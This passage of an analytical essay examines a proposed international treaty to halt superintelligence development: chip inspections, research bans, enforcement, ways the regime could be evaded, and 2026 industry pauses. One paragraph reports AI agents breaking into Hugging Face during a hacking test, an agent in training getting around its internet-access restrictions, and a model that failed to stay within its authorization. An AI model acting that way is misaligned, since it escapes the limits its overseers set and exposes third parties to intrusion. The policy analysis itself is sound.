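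At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the registered chips. They could measure power use, install tamper-proof cameras, and rerun some of the declared work to check the results. They could also require slow connections between chips, because training currently needs much faster connections than running a finished model. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Inspectors could also track new chips from the factory onwards, because very few companies make them and only one, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them.

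The draft also prohibits research that would make general AI more capable or cheaper to train, improve AI chips, or help people train AI outside the monitored facilities. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical.

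Members couldn't sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to states that stay out. If one of those states tried to build an ASI, members would normally begin with sanctions, then could resort to cyberattacks or military strikes on its AI hardware. Members would agree in advance not to treat a proportionate strike of this kind as aggression. A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up its large clusters and chip-making equipment, and the remaining members could still attack its hardware if it later worked towards an ASI.

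The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions only when alignment researchers have solved problems for years and agree on which methods work, among other conditions. They think this might take decades.

### Where it could break

The proposal assumes that inspectors can find nearly all the hardware. The table shows how long hidden clusters of various sizes would take to reach the 10²⁴ limit and how easily Scher and colleagues think governments could find them.

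| H100s or equivalent | Time to perform 10²⁴ FLOP | How hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 3 hours | easy |
| 10,000 | about 1 day | probably easy |
| 1,000 | about 12 days | unclear |
| 100 | about 4 months | possibly quite difficult |

A secret cluster of 1,000 chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, ten times what was needed to train DeepSeek-V3, though nobody knows whether that would be enough to train an ASI. According to Scher and colleagues, smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, far more than such a cluster would need.

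Inspectors also have less power than they first appear to. A member may demand to see a suspicious site within 24 hours, but the coalition's executive council must agree unanimously, and at first only the United States and China sit on it. Either could veto an inspection of its own territory, though doing so would look suspicious. In practice, each would have to rely on its satellites and spies, and on whistleblowers, whom members promise to protect and give asylum.

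Better algorithms would slowly undermine any fixed limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years of that, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP could do what took 2.4 × 10²⁶ at the start. The ban on research should slow this down, but even if the requirement fell by a factor of only 1.3 a year, it would be 190 times lower after twenty years. The coalition could lower the limits in response, but eventually it would have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. A few researchers working on a completely different kind of AI might also need so little hardware that nobody would notice them.

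In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it wasn't obvious that existing AI systems could advance AI research much, so inspectors could concentrate on the training of new ones. They warned that governments would otherwise have to police how people *use* AI, which would be much more intrusive. Their assumption became harder to defend a year later, when OpenAI announced its automated research intern. The draft would let people continue to run existing models, and an AI that can improve algorithms could help its users get around the limits on training.

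Enforcement is hardest against the two leaders. The draft leaves their chips intact, so a country that expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months. Sanctions would be unlikely to work that quickly, which would leave the other members threatening sabotage, as states can already do without a treaty. If every country had destroyed its chips and chip factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues rejected this option because the world would lose the benefits of existing AI, and because they think inspections can be enough.

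Governments could also misuse the agreement's powers to control access to large amounts of computing power, read companies' training data, and follow scientists' careers. A country might attack a rival's data centre on a pretext. The executive council reviews such attacks afterwards, but the United States and China could each block a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because whoever builds an aligned superintelligence could gain unrivalled power, and between one and ten people might control it. This is a good argument for a halt if those are the only two options, but a weaker argument for a council that lets two governments judge their own conduct.

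### Whether AI could persuade people to agree

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist. An AI that created it by informing or persuading the public would perform something like a weak pivotal act, since it wouldn't need to overcome anyone's defences. Yudkowsky mocked this idea in *AGI Ruin* with his example of GPT-4 arguing on Twitter.

Yet the GPT models did affect politics soon afterwards. MIRI lists the release of ChatGPT among the developments that made people take the risk of extinction seriously. What the AI could do alarmed people, and human writers then supplied the arguments. So AI has already helped change minds about a halt, although nobody set it that task and the change was far too small to produce an agreement.

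*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, provides better evidence that AI can also win arguments. The AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. The donations were real money, which makes the result more convincing than a survey of opinions would be.

But a donor can decide alone and gives up little. A head of government who agrees to a halt gives up a possible military and economic advantage, and has advisers and voters who will object. Opponents of a halt can use persuasive AI too, and AI companies would have more money to spend on it. If both campaigns become three times as effective, neither gains an advantage. Support for a treaty would also have to last for decades, and people persuaded by AI to support it could later be persuaded to change their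 minds.

The operators would also have reason to fear an AI this persuasive, as they would the predictive models described earlier. Having a weaker AI explain the evidence would be safer, but people already explain it themselves.

### The moves towards slowing down in 2026

Companies seem to have paused more because of accidents than because of arguments. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had suspended part of its training for two weeks. According to the Press Trust of India, the company announced a broader pause in September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do.

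Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called for companies to coordinate the speed of development and for governments to cooperate. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the pace needed to slow.

These are the first signs that leading developers will hold back during the window, as Yudkowsky hoped. But each company decides for itself when to resume, and a pause of a few weeks takes up only a small part of the time a rival needs to catch up.

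The American government, by contrast, was trying to win the AI race. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's statement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his promise that the United States would stay ahead of China. They add that a congressional commission had recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. They also argue that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an agreement may depend more on persuading Washington than Beijing, although China might race harder if it thought it could win.

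Even so, the two governments agreed in late September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold regular talks about advanced AI. A few days later, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", and nobody can enforce it in court.

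Scher and colleagues describe six stages by which governments might reach the agreement they propose and then go beyond it. The first two consist of declarations, shared information and secure lines of communication, and the talks between the United States and China would fit there. Limits on training begin at the third. Neither the talks nor the accord limits how large a model anyone may train, and the companies' pauses bind only the companies themselves. A careful developer in October 2026 therefore had the same rivals as in June and much the same reasons to hurry, so none of these moves was pivotal in the strict sense. They could still make a later agreement easier, since governments that already report accidents to each other have less left to negotiate.

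### A pivotal act, or time for one

A working halt would change the situation far more than any of this, because the first builders of AGI would no longer face a deadline set by their rivals. Whether the halt would be a pivotal act depends on what happens before it ends.

Suppose again that a halt collapses at a constant rate *h*, and that researchers have a constant rate *r* of finding a reliable way to align a superintelligence. The chance that they find it before the halt collapses is

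*r* / (*r* + *h*).

If *h* is 5 percent a year and *r* is 3 percent, the chance of success is about 38 percent. Without a halt, and with one year left before somebody builds an ASI, it would be about 3 percent. An act that raises the chance from 3 to 38 percent surely counts as drastic, even though it will probably fail. But if *r* is only 0.3 percent, the halt raises the chance to about 6 percent and mostly postpones the catastrophe, so whether the treaty is pivotal could depend on *r*.

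Arbital's examples suggest that an international halt would be at most a borderline pivotal act. Even a world government that monitors dangerous technology is listed as a borderline case, and a treaty that members can leave is weaker than that. Yudkowsky and Soares would use the time gained by a halt to enhance human intelligence, partly because they don't think people as they are now should attempt alignment at all.

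The formula also depends on everyone recognizing a solution when it arrives. MIRI's strategy update acknowledges that regulators may struggle to tell when it is safe to continue. They would be judging a method for controlling something nobody has built, probably under pressure from companies and voters who had waited for years. If they accepted a solution that didn't work, the halt would end as planned, but the superintelligence that followed would still be unaligned.
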